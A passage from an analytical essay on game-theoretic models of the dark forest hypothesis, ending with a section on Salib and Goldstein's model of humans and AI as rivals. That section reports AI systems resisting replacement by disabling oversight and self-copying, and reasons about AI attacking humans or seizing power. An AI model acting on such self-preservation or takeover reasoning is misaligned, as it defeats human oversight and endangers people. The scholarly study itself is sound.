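The planet's survival depends much more on the cost of a strike than on the number of potential attackers. If firing costs a thousandth of what it gains, the planet is almost certain to be destroyed. If it costs nine-tenths, the chance that any of a large number of attackers fires is only about 10 per cent. Navarro and Pereau also write that "a world-killer will always emerge", which is a stronger claim than this formula justifies for a single round. It is more plausible over many rounds, since even a 10 per cent chance per round makes an eventual strike likely.

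But treating *v* as positive assumes most of what Liu has to prove, because *v* is positive only if every civilisation is better off when the stranger dies. If most would rather have a neighbour to learn from, they have no reason to fire even if firing had no downside, and the planet is in danger only from the exceptions. A single civilisation that enjoys killing would still be enough to destroy it, and would not hold back however many others might fire instead.

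### Hiding

The argument for hiding is stronger than the argument for striking. Ou shows that hiding is better whenever the extra risk of extinction from broadcasting, multiplied by the value of survival, exceeds the benefits of contact plus the burden of staying hidden. Suppose that broadcasting raises a civilisation's chance of being found by 1 percentage point, and that being found raises its risk of extinction by 5 points. Broadcasting then adds a 1 in 2,000 risk of extinction, so the civilisation should hide if it values survival more than 2,000 times as much as everything it would gain by broadcasting.

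The argument for hiding works if only a few civilisations are hostile, even if the rest are peaceful and would never strike out of fear. In one of Navarro and Pereau's games, hiding is even a dominant strategy, but only because they assume that somebody will destroy any civilisation that reveals its position.

But contact might also help a civilisation survive, which would give even one that cared only about survival a reason to broadcast. Suppose broadcasting also gave us an extra 1 per cent chance of finding a friendly civilisation whose advice would cut our other risks of extinction by 10 percentage points. That would lower our risk by 1 in 1,000, twice as much as broadcasting added.

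The economics writer Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, disputes that civilisations can hide. Space is mostly transparent, and humans have already begun to observe planets around other stars. Smith estimates that a telescope array would have to be as big as Saturn's orbit to see an object 1 centimetre wide from ten light-years away. By the same estimate, an array a few thousand kilometres across could make out features 10 kilometres wide. An advanced civilisation could also send probes. Smith argues that if the most powerful civilisations wanted to kill everyone they could see, they would search every star, and humanity would not still be here.

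A defender can reply that hiding need not be perfect. Ou's result requires only that broadcasting makes a civilisation easier to find, and a quiet species with no giant structures may look much like any other life on a planet. But this reply makes the Earth's long history, discussed earlier, a problem for the other half of Liu's theory. If the hunters spared a planet of microbes to save effort, strikes must take more effort than Liu assumes.

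Smith also asks who would do the exterminating if everyone avoided building anything that others could see. A hidden civilisation could perhaps do it by collecting the energy slowly, without building anything enormous, though the launch might be harder to hide. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the thousand-tonne ship described earlier carries about as much energy as humanity now uses in two centuries, but the Sun gives off that much in less than a thousandth of a second.

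Smith distinguishes Liu's claim from the older fear, found in Brin, that a few exterminators keep everyone else quiet. It can be reasonable to fear an attack even when it is not reasonable to strike first. Ou's results support this distinction, because a few hostile civilisations are enough to justify hiding, but striking is safer for a peaceful civilisation only if strikes usually work.

### Two simulated forests

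Ou also tested both halves of the theory in simulations. In the first simulation, a hundred civilisations inherit their habits from earlier survivors. One in ten is hostile, attacks succeed 70 per cent of the time, and messages and weapons travel at the speed of light. In all twelve runs, the share of civilisations that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less.

Striking nearly died out too, falling to 2 per cent or less of non-hostile civilisations. This is surprising because the two-player model implies that striking is risk-dominant with these numbers. But in the simulation, two civilisations rarely found each other at the same time. Those that struck mostly killed neighbours that had not noticed them, so they risked a failed or visible attack while removing few real threats. Striking lasted only when Ou made three in ten civilisations hostile, raised the success rate to 95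 per cent and made strikes invisible to everyone else. These conditions are close to the ones Liu assumes.

In the second simulation, civilisations start small and grow, with occasional sudden leaps. They learn from what they see and use Ou's formulas to decide what to do. The ones that were not hostile behaved very differently towards neighbours of different sizes:

| Size of the neighbour | How often they struck it |
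|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
| Larger | Never |

In the simulation, civilisations of equal strength left each other alone because a failed strike was dangerous. Strong civilisations killed small neighbours in case they grew, since small neighbours could do little harm in return. Removing all the hostile civilisations made almost no difference. Only about 13 per cent of newcomers lasted 100 steps, and most of the others died before they had found anybody. Without sudden leaps, civilisations struck about half as often. When civilisations were equally strong and did not grow, none struck first, and 87 per cent of newcomers lasted 100 steps.

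This is much closer to Liu's forest, and it suggests that his fourth premise matters more than his third. But the result depends heavily on how much Ou chose to make a strike reduce the striker's payoff. The reduction was 0.05 per cent of the value a civilisation places on its survival. When Ou raised it to 5 per cent, non-hostile civilisations struck only about 1 per cent of the neighbours they found.

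## Retaliation and unseen witnesses, 2013 to 2026

Ou chose the numerical penalty for striking in the simulated forest. In a real galaxy, the penalty might come from survivors of the attack or from a third party, meaning any agent other than the attacker and its target that may see the strike and act on it. Korhonen argued in 2013 that a sensible attacker should fear both.

His argument starts with a dilemma for the attacker. If the victim could never hurt the attacker, killing the victim would make the attacker no safer and would eliminate a possible trading partner. If the victim could hurt the attacker, it could also retaliate, so any species that fears the victim enough to strike should also fear its retaliation.

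The argument is weakest on timing, because a species that is harmless now but will be dangerous in 300 years gives others a reason to attack today, when it cannot hit back. Korhonen accepts this, and compares any paranoid aliens listening to us to the United States between 1945 and 1949. Such aliens could probably hurt us badly, but every year brings us closer to being able to retaliate. Much therefore depends on whether an attack can arrive before we gain that ability.

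### Four dangers for the attacker

An attacker has to act on old information. Korhonen calculates that if the galaxy held a million evenly spaced civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. Even if a weapon moved at almost the speed of light, the attacker's information would be about 400 years old when it arrived. An attack that reached the Earth in 2026 would have been based on how the Earth was in 1626. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay is almost 900 years. In that time a victim could settle other planets, or become strong enough to withstand the attack and work out where it came from.

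Some of the victims may survive. Korhonen writes that 5,000 survivors, growing by 1 per cent a year, would number seven billion in little more than 700 years. In fact, it would take about 1,400 years at that rate, and 700 years would require growth of 2 per cent. But even 1,400 years is a short respite for an attacker that wanted permanent safety, and it would now have a hostile neighbour. The attacker could leave machines behind to hunt for survivors, but this would make the operation much bigger and easier to notice.

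Third parties may also conclude that they will be attacked next. Korhonen thinks these third parties are most likely offshoots of the victim's or the attacker's species, because advanced species are probably rare and their colonies stay in touch. Offshoots of the attacker's species have particular reason to worry, since they need the same kinds of planet as the attacker, and anyone who retaliates may not tell the two apart.

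A victim that looks primitive may be advanced. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sailing boats off a modern seaside resort and decides that his galleon is safe. An advanced civilisation could even fake primitive signals to see who attacks, as Hanson had also suggested.

Korhonen argues that an attack is risky at any distance. If civilisations are far apart, the victim has centuries to spread out. If they are close together, there are many of them, and one will probably see the attack. This is true on average, but an attacker decides about one particular victim. Two species could be close neighbours by chance in an otherwise empty region, and the weaker one would then have neither time to spread out nor likely witnesses to deter an attack. Korhonen thinks humanity's vulnerable period may end within about a century, in which case only attackers with forces ready within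 roughly 100 light-years could exploit it.

### How likely is punishment?

Korhonen combines these dangers in one formula. The attacker escapes punishment only if it has identified the right targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third party able and willing to attack it:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party)

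If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each condition, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance is 34 per cent. To reduce the chance to 1 per cent, it would have to be about 99.75 per cent sure of each of the four. Such confidence normally comes from practice, and Korhonen doubts that anyone has fought and survived enough interstellar wars to have it.

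Multiplying the four probabilities is correct only if they are independent, or if the attacker estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Otherwise the answer depends on how often the failures occur together:

| How sure the attacker is of each condition | All four failures coincide | Failures are independent | Failures never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 5% | 18.5% | 20% |
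| **90%** | 10% | 34% | 40% |

Korhonen's figures are near the top of each range. In practice, the failures probably overlap. An attacker that has never noticed a colony will also fail to hit or destroy it, so one mistake could cause three of the four failures.

The formula also assumes that every failure leads to punishment, though Korhonen admits that survivors might never find out who attacked them, or might prefer to hide. If only half of all failures led to effective retaliation, his 18.5 per cent would fall to about 9.

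Even a 9 per cent chance of total destruction would meet Korhonen's standard for deterrence. He bases the standard on a study of nuclear forces, which assumed that the ability to destroy ten cities would deter either the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities held about 8 per cent of the country's population, so he infers that an expected loss of between 1 and 10 per cent of everything the attacker has may be a credible deterrent.

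The comparison is incomplete because the two governments were choosing between an attack and an uneasy peace that they expected to survive. An 18.5 per cent chance of being destroyed if it strikes will deter a species that puts the risk of waiting at 10 per cent, but not one that puts it at 30 per cent. Korhonen's formula covers only the risk of striking.

Waiting could be unusually dangerous for some species. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, study civilisations that live on ships moving so fast that time passes more slowly for them. If their clocks ran 10,000 times slower than ours, a planet could go from its first farms to spaceflight in about one of their years. Reiss and Feng think these civilisations would have a strong motive for dark forest behaviour, because enemies could arise so quickly and the ships are fragile.

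### The effect on the strike threshold

The running example, where peace was worth 3 and the strike threshold was 1/6, shows both sides of the comparison. Suppose any strike now carries an expected penalty of 2 points, perhaps because there is a 10 per cent chance that a third party will inflict a loss of 20.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | −10, 0 |
| **A strikes** | 0, −10 | −7, −7 |

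Striking is now worth −7*p* to A, where *p* is the probability that B will strike, and waiting is still worth 3 − 13*p*. Striking is better only when *p* is above 1/2. A fairly small penalty has tripled the threshold, so war is no longer risk-dominant.

More generally, a penalty of *k* points raises the threshold to (1 + *k*)/6. At 5 points the threshold reaches 1, so A would wait even if it were certain that B would attack. The penalty can also deter a strike motivated by greed. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where striking a peaceful rival was worth 4, a penalty of 2 makes striking no longer dominant, and A strikes only if *p* is above 1/4.

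This penalty applies to every species that strikes, including one defending itself. If third parties could identify and punish only attacks on a rival that had waited, the threshold would be 3/8. This fairer punishment would deter less, because a species that strikes out of fear could hope to be excused.

For a penalty to deter an attack, the striker also has to believe in it. A third party that the striker doesn't know about may still punish the attack, but it won't deter the striker.

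### Other hunters in the forest

Liu's hunters shoot at anyone they find and otherwise stay silent. Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, points out that these two habits conflict, because a hunter cannot be sure that its shot will go unnoticed. Killing a child may attract more skilful hunters looking for the killer. Yu therefore revises Liu's rule to recommend hiding from unknown dangers, and advises a civilisation that discovers another to reduce its contact with the outside rather than observe or eliminate it.

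Yu's objection is most damaging if Liu is right about everything else. Suppose that any civilisation that reveals its position dies, and that a strike has a 5 per cent chance of revealing where it came from. The strike then carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction, so it makes sense only if the neighbour posed a greater risk. In a friendlier galaxy, other civilisations might see the strike and do nothing. A believer in the dark forest can reply that a careful civilisation would strike from somewhere far from home. Hiding is also little help against a neighbour that has already found us.

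Jebari and Asker draw a more hopeful conclusion from the unseen crowd. They begin with what the discovery of one neighbour tells us about the rest. Suppose we think there is a 99 per cent chance that the galaxy holds only a thousand civilisations and a 1 per cent chance that it holds a million. Then we find one within 50 light-years. That discovery is about a thousand times more likely in the crowded galaxy, so we should now be about 91 per cent confident that the galaxy is crowded. (The numbers are illustrative.)

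If there are many civilisations and none has attacked us, something may be holding them back. Jebari and Asker argue that we need not know what it is. If we and our neighbour each assume the other is unlikely to attack, neither has to strike first out of fear, and both escape the Hobbesian trap.

However, the reason the others hold back matters. If they fear punishment, we have a good reason to copy their restraint, but if they have not noticed us, our safety so far is no evidence of how a neighbour that has noticed us would act. Using our own survival as evidence is also a problem, because species that had died in an attack would not be around to draw the opposite conclusion. And the argument works only if the neighbour reasons the same way.

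A third party could also attack purely out of fear, without any wish to punish or protect anyone. Suppose C has a strike threshold of 1/6 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A will attack it. If C then sees A destroy B and raises its estimate to 20 per cent, the risk is above the threshold and C does better to strike A.

Tan's *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?*, another preprint from September 2026, simulates something like this. As Dam describes it, civilisations enter and leave a bounded galaxy, and nearby observers become more hostile when they see an attack. An attacker considers that its target may retaliate if the attack fails, but ignores what the observers will do. Tan concludes that a dark forest is a phase that appears only under certain conditions. Tan built the observers' hostility into the simulation as a rule, so the results cannot show whether real witnesses would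 become more aggressive, hide or look for allies.

### Bystanders who stay out

Korhonen expects peaceful civilisations to join forces against an aggressor, and cites simulations of international relations in which aggressive states did worse in the long run than peaceful but vigilant states that cooperated. But bystanders have often let an aggressor take its victims one at a time. In 1938 Hitler presented his claim to the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia, as a limited grievance about ethnic Germans, and Britain and France gave way. The Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi called his method of removing opponents one by one "salami tactics".

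Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, explain how bystanders can fail to resist an attacker even when they are rational and would gain by resisting together. When an attacker moves against one victim, a bystander that could be the next victim has to decide whether to help. It would help if it knew it was next, but the attacker may have wanted only the first victim, and then the bystander would be fighting unnecessarily.

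In one example, a victim loses 1 point if it is conquered and 0.4 points for fighting, whatever the outcome. The attacker beats a lone defender 80 per cent of the time and two defenders 20 per cent of the time. A defender that fights alone therefore loses 1.2 points on average, which is worse than surrendering, so the first victim surrenders if the bystander stays out. If they fight together, each loses 0.6 points on average, so the bystander should help only if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that it is next.

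The attacker's gain from each victim is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 point, and it attacks the more valuable one first. It loses *c* points each time it attacks. If it expects surrender, it attacks when at least one victim is worth more than *c*, which has probability 1 − *c*². Both are worth more than *c* with probability (1 − *c*)². After seeing the first attack, the bystander therefore puts its chance of being next at (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

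| Cost of an attack | Bystander's chance of being next if the first victim surrenders | What the victims do | Chance of a first attack | Chance that the second victim is involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 82% | Resist together | 50% | 50% |
| **0.2** | 67% | Resist together | 0% | 0% |
| **0.25** | 60% | Surrender one at a time | 94% | 56% |
| **0.5** | 33% | Surrender one at a time | 75% | 25% |

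Increasing the cost of attacking from 0.2 to 0.25 raises the chance of an attack from zero to 94 per cent. When attacks are costly, a bystander that sees one assumes the attacker must have had a special reason and stays out, so the attacker no longer has to fear a united defence. The cost includes damage to the attacker's reputation, so witnesses may find it easier to explain away a crime as an exception if everyone considers it unthinkable.

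United resistance is still possible at the higher costs, because fighting is also rational for each victim if it expects the other to fight. The last two rows show what happens if the victims settle on the outcome the attacker prefers. Che and colleagues also find that wishful thinking makes this outcome easier to sustain, because a bystander that finds it painful to believe it is next will tolerate more danger before it acts.

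This is a serious objection to Korhonen's argument about witnesses, but it applies less well to a preventive extermination. A conqueror can claim limited aims, as Hitler did over the Sudetenland. A species that destroyed its neighbour because it might become dangerous has given a reason that applies to every other growing species. In the model's terms, the victims' fates are highly correlated, and Che and colleagues find that a higher correlation makes the victims harder to divide. A striker would therefore do better to hide its reasoning or invent a grievance against the species it destroyed.

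A victim that expects extermination also has little more to lose by fighting. If fighting meant losing 0.1 points instead of 0.4, the bystander would help once its chance of being next was above 30 per cent, and even a lone defender would do better to fight.

But the model depends on a bystander being able to choose whether to join the first victim's defence, and a fast weapon takes away that choice. By the time light from the attack reaches the bystander, there may be nobody left to defend. The bystander can still attack the aggressor, but only alone.

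### An incomplete list of neighbours

Korhonen and Yu think unseen agents make striking more dangerous. In a preprint, Dam points out that such agents could just as easily make waiting more dangerous. An unseen enemy might be watching our neighbour and find us only because we made friendly contact. An unseen ally might help us only if we struck. If these dangers lowered the value of waiting, rather than striking, by 2 points in the running example, waiting would be worth 1 or −12 and striking 2 or −5, so striking would be dominant.

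Dam considers a species that has found a rival and wants to survive as long as possible. The species can strike, collaborate or do neither. It can never be certain that it knows about everyone nearby, because light takes time to arrive and even a careful search can miss something. Dam calls this an open roster.

Even if the species knows that the rival will attack it, and that striking is the best choice if nobody else is involved, it cannot know that striking is best. Some unseen agent may be about to destroy the rival anyway, and may then protect the species if it has held back and attack it if it has struck. Nothing the species has seen rules this out. Dam proves that a similar scenario is possible whatever the species chooses and however well it understands the rival, unless it knows that every other choice would destroy it.

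This result is weak on its own, because we can rarely know that any decision is best, and we decide anyway by judging what is likely. Dam's second result is more useful because it shows how unlikely it must be that unseen agents are involved before a species can safely ignore them.

Time in the model passes in steps, and the species wants to be alive at the start of as many steps as possible. The result uses four quantities:

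- *n* is the number of steps after the first.
- *a* is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks.
- *m* is how many more steps the better course is expected to give than the alternative, if no unseen agent acts.
- *w* is the probability that an unseen agent does act, by attacking the species, helping it or striking the rival.

In the worst case for the course that looked better, unseen agents attack the species soon after it takes that course, but would have protected it almost perfectly if it had taken the other. It then loses almost *a*(*n* − 1) steps by its choice. Its average gain from the course is therefore at least

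(1 − *w*)*m* − *w* × *a*(*n* − 1)

This is zero when *w* equals *m*/(*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)). Up to that threshold, the course is the better choice whatever the species believes about unseen agents' intentions. Above it, some belief about those intentions would make the other course better. Since *m* is always less than *a*(*n* − 1), the threshold is below one half.

### The case of a known aggressor

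Dam applies the formula to a rival that is certain to attack in every step after the first, with a 99 per cent chance of success each time. A strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the rival, and the species has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. This should be about the easiest case in which to justify striking first.

Over two later steps, the species can expect 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does neither, so the difference, *m*, is 0.72. Unseen agents could take away at most 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. The threshold is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or 0.445.

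| Later steps | Expected steps gained by striking if no unseen agent acts | Most that unseen agents could reverse | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| **6** | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| **200** | 7.3 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

The threshold falls because a species with a 10 per cent chance of dying in every step will not last long even if it destroys the rival. Striking can therefore extend its survival by only about seven steps, however far ahead it looks, while a powerful unseen helper could keep it alive for nearly all of the two hundred steps.

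The fall to 0.039 depends on that almost perfect helper. If help could raise the chance of surviving a step only to 95 per cent, the threshold over two hundred steps would be about 0.30. If unseen agents might attack but never helped, it would be 0.474, slightly higher than the threshold over two steps. So a species that doubts it has such a helper can strike a known aggressor with much more confidence than the table suggests.

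The thresholds also depend on how far away an unseen agent is. Those in the table allow for one close enough to react by the next step. If the nearest one needed five steps to react, the threshold over six steps would rise from 0.398 to 0.768. But the species would have to assume that distance, because it cannot rule out a closer agent that it has not detected.

With Korhonen's million evenly spread civilisations, the chance that at least one is within 100 light-years of a given star is about 41 per cent, and it would also have to notice what was happening and act. A species facing a known aggressor could reasonably think the probability of an unseen agent acting was below the 0.445 threshold. It would be much harder to be confident that the probability was below 0.039 over two hundred steps, particularly after finding one neighbour, which makes others more likely.

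A species above the threshold may still be right to strike. The threshold allows for the belief about unseen agents that is least favorable to striking, and a species may have good reasons to believe something else. If it thought these agents were as likely to reward a strike as to punish it, and by the same amount, their effects would cancel out and the decision would again depend on the known rival.

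### How a strike can divert a stronger attacker

Unseen agents can change the result of a strike even if they do not care about it. Dam gives an example in which a species gains by striking a rival that was never going to attack it. Two hostile agents that the species has not seen are nearby. The strong one has already located the species and can make only one attack, which destroys its target 99 per cent of the time. The weak one succeeds only 10 per cent of the time and does not yet know that the species exists.

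If the species does nothing, the strong agent attacks it, because that attack is worth 0.891 to the strong agent and the best alternative target is worth 0.847. If the species strikes its harmless neighbour, the weak agent notices and attacks the species first. The species may then already be dead when the strong agent's weapon arrives, so attacking it is worth only 0.803, and the strong agent chooses the other target.

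The strike raises the species' expected survival time from 1.97 steps to 4.87, out of seven. It does this only by attracting an enemy that will probably miss, which delays an attack by one that would almost certainly have hit. The strike doesn't frighten or weaken anybody.

The example works only if the alternative target is worth between 0.803 and 0.891 to the strong agent, so it would be irrational for a species to attack a neighbour in the hope that its unknown enemies fit this pattern. Dam uses the example to show that an unseen attacker can have ordinary reasons for sparing a species that has struck and attacking one that has not. Friendly contact could have the same effect as a strike if it revealed the species to the weak agent.

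### Arguments for peace

Dam writes that the results "recommend no course", and they limit arguments for peace as much as arguments for war. Suppose the rival always returns cooperation, and the species is certain to survive any step in which the two cooperate and nobody attacks it. Over sixty later steps, cooperating then beats doing nothing whatever else the species believes about unseen agents, but only if their chance of acting is at most 0.459. That is barely higher than the figure for striking a known aggressor over two steps.

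The case for peace is stronger if we can rule out unseen helpers. The threshold for cooperating then rises to 0.85, while the threshold for striking first always stays below 0.5. But this advantage depends on having a particular kind of partner, and it would not help a species that could not tell whether its neighbour would cooperate.

Ten of the sixteen treatments that Dam examined, including the models of Che and colleagues and of Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, assume that all the relevant parties are already known. Dam did not choose the sixteen by any fixed rule, so the count is weak evidence about the wider literature. These models may still give the right answer where outsiders are unlikely to interfere, as may be the case for two neighbours in an empty region. Korhonen's warning about witnesses also depends on how outsiders would act, because their possible presence is a reason for restraint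 only if they are more likely to punish a species for striking than for making contact.

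## Humans and AI systems as rivals, 2024 to 2026

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the argument for striking first to humans and AI systems with conflicting goals. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, first circulated the paper in 2024. They focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are at least as capable as people at most valuable work and can carry out long plans on their own. Nobody knows how to reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend, so it may pursue different ones.

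The argument covers only AI systems of moderate power, meaning roughly human ability with a wide margin either way. Humans could switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one could get rid of humans at almost no risk to itself.

### Why each side would attack

In the model, humans are one player and AI is the other. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, and ignoring means leaving it alone. Humans might attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, while an AI might use cyberattacks, engineered diseases or drones. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

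| | Humans ignore | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ignores** | 3,000; 3,000 | 0; 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000; 0 | 1,000; 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does 2,000 better by attacking a peaceful rival and 1,000 better by attacking a hostile one, so attacking is the dominant strategy. Each side ends up with 1,000, when it would have had 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

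The human payoffs come largely from property law. A company owns its AI and everything the AI earns. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the company has good reason to replace or retrain it. The AI cannot achieve its goals if either happens, so it has good reason to resist. If it harmed one executive, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side, so a limited rebellion would be foolish. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting the AI down, but everyone shares the risk that it will fight back.

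Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that other systems with different goals would replace them. The models tried to disable their oversight and to copy themselves to other computers. This is evidence that an AI may resist replacement, but we can't infer from it whether a more capable one would think a war with humanity was worthwhile.

Threats of punishment are little help, because an AI that already expects humans to destroy it has nothing more to lose.

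The result depends on the payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. One side's dependence on the other would not be enough to keep the peace. Suppose an AI needed people to repair its data centres, so that attacking peaceful humans was worth only 2,500 to it. It would then prefer to leave them alone, but humans would still gain by attacking a peaceful AI, and an AI that knew this would attack as well. If humans depended on the AI just as much, the game would have a peaceful equilibrium, and each side would attack only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 1/3.

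### A rival that humans make

Unlike an alien species, an AI exists only if people build it. They also decide when to build it and have some influence over its goals. The simplest way to avoid the rivalry is not to build the AI. Salib and Goldstein think it might be wise to ban dangerous systems until somebody can make them safe, but they see political and practical obstacles to a ban and ask what to do if someone builds the systems anyway.

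Humans and AI would also share a planet, along with its power stations and communication networks. They could talk without waiting decades for a reply, and the AI would have learned human languages from human writing. This makes trade and inspection much easier than between stars. But it also means either side could attack with hardly any warning, and a war would damage things both need.

An AI can copy itself, so a shutdown might miss a copy, just as a strike on a species might miss a hidden colony. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies with the same goals could act as a single player if they could coordinate. People can also alter an AI instead of destroying it, but an AI that cares only about its present goals would resist alteration almost as hard as destruction.

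The ability to alter an AI also makes its promises harder to trust. The earlier worry was that a friendly rival's descendants might want something else. A company can cause such a change deliberately by retraining its AI, so people would need to know who controls the AI as well as what it wants today.

### Why a right not to be harmed fails

One possible remedy is to give AI systems a legal right not to be deleted or have their goals changed. Salib and Goldstein model this right as a penalty that makes humans treat a peaceful AI less badly, but humans can still exploit the AI by making it work almost entirely for them.

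| | Humans ignore | Humans exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI obeys** | 3,000; 3,000 | 1,500; 3,500 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000; 0 | 1,000; 1,000 |

Compared with the first table, the right moves 1,500 points from humans to an AI that doesn't fight. If humans exploit the AI, it now does better by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000). If the AI obeys, humans do better by exploiting it (3,500) than by ignoring it (3,000). The only equilibrium is for humans to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey, which is better for both than war.

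This peace depends on people treating the AI badly. If they treated it more kindly and left it alone, the AI would gain by attacking them.

It is also sensitive to the payoffs. The right has to give the AI more than 1,000 points, or the AI will fight, and it has to leave humans with more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting the AI. Both are possible when attacking a peaceful rival yields 5,000 points to divide. If it yielded 3,999, the game without rights would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no right could satisfy both conditions.

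Salib and Goldstein conclude that the right could then never produce a safe equilibrium. That is slightly too strong, because they consider only equilibria in which neither side randomises. If the right is worth 1,001 points, there is also an equilibrium in which the AI attacks only about 0.2 per cent of the time. That share rises to about a third if the right is worth 1,500 points, so a more generous right makes war more likely. This supports their view that a small error in setting the right's value could be disastrous.

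The AI also has little reason to believe that the right will last. Everything it gains from the right comes from humans, who would be better off revoking it, and the more generous the right, the more they would gain by doing so. An AI that expects humans to revoke it is back in the first game and should attack. This commitment problem gets worse if humans expect the AI to grow stronger, because they then have a reason to strike while they can still win.

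### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the rights that companies already have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

Contracts solve a small prisoner's dilemma. In their example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 points if both keep a bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps it, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Without a court, each does better by cheating, so they don't trade. If there is a court, a victim can sue, and both end up with 2. Each side now does better by keeping the bargain, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other keeps it and 2 instead of 1 if the other cheats.

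A contract between humans and an AI not to destroy each other would not work, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But they could make ordinary bargains, such as trading a new vaccine for computing time. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue would stop people from threatening to damage it to get a better price.

Trade changes the larger game because it can continue, while a successful attack happens only once. Each trade is worth 3 points to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 points, slightly more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful rival. That much trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which peace is the best outcome for both sides but mutual attack is still an equilibrium.

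At 1,667 trades, however, the peace would be extremely nervous. A side that waits risks getting nothing if the other attacks, and it gains only 1 point over attacking if the other waits. The strike threshold shows how much more trade the two sides need:

| Trades expected | Value of peace | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **1,667** | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| **2,000** | 6,000 | 50% |
| **3,000** | 9,000 | 80% |
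| **5,000** | 15,000 | 91% |

Salib and Goldstein write that risk dominance favours cooperation. With these payoffs, that is true only after more than 2,000 trades. Their appendix has a smaller example in which three trades are worth 4 points each, attacking a peaceful rival is worth 10, and mutual attack is worth 2. If the other side is equally likely to trade or attack, trading and attacking both average 6 points, so neither is risk-dominant.

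The figures also leave out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally mean more trades were needed, but if the parties are impatient enough, no number of trades will do. If each trade counts for 99.9 per cent as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 points. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, each trade must count for more than 99.94 per cent as much as the one before. This condition is easier to meet when trade is frequent. With one trade a day, it means valuing next year at a little over 80 per cent of this year, and with one a week, at about 97 per cent. A chance greater than 1 in 1,667 that each trade will be the last has the same effect as impatience.

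Cooperation also requires a game with no fixed number of rounds, as Salib and Goldstein accept. In their model, an attacker loses everything it has already earned from trade. More realistically, it would keep those earnings, so each side would compare the 5,000 points from attacking with the value of the trades still to come. If both knew that trade would stop after 10,000 rounds, each would attack by the time 1,666 rounds were left, since those would be worth only 4,998 points. Expecting that, each would do better to attack a round earlier, and so on back to the first round.

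In support, they cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies suggest that trade can reduce hostility, but neither involved groups that could have wiped each other out at little risk.

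The courts are another weak point. Hobbes thought that agreements need a power above both parties, and here the courts belong to one party, the humans. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote, because taking their money would destroy a valuable trade. That is usually true, but one of their examples shows how it can fail. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants couldn't recover their money and became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The Inquisition continued even though it was ruining the country's trade.

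### What people would have to sell

An AI might buy land or computers from humans, but only until it had all it wanted. Salib and Goldstein therefore accept that lasting peace depends on human labour remaining valuable. People may stay better than AI at some jobs for a while, but Salib and Goldstein expect that to end too, leaving comparative advantage as the only source of that value.

Their example is a lawyer who pays an accountant to prepare her tax return, even though she could do it faster herself, because her time is worth more in legal work. They borrow the application to AI from Noah Smith, the economics writer who also criticised the dark forest hypothesis. An AI whose main goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers, even if it could do the job better itself.

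But a lawyer is short of time, while an AI can make more copies of itself until it runs short of something the copies need. Salib and Goldstein agree that it matters a great deal which resource that is. If advanced chips are scarce, people are useful, because their work frees chips for other tasks and they don't need such chips to live. If energy is scarce, people use up energy the AI needs, and it would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

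Comparative advantage shows that two parties do better by trading than by coexisting without trade, but not that either is better off because the other exists. Suppose that the power needed to support one worker could run two more chips, and that the worker's labour frees only one chip for other work. The AI would rather employ the worker than leave them idle, but it would get one more chip's worth of work by taking the power and letting the worker die.

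Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with people generally becomes more valuable as an AI improves, because the AI's time becomes more valuable. In this example, that doesn't change which option is better for the AI. If each chip did ten times as much useful work, the one chip that the worker frees would be worth ten times as much, but so would the two chips that the worker's power could run. If the chips also got better at the worker's job, the worker would free less than one chip.

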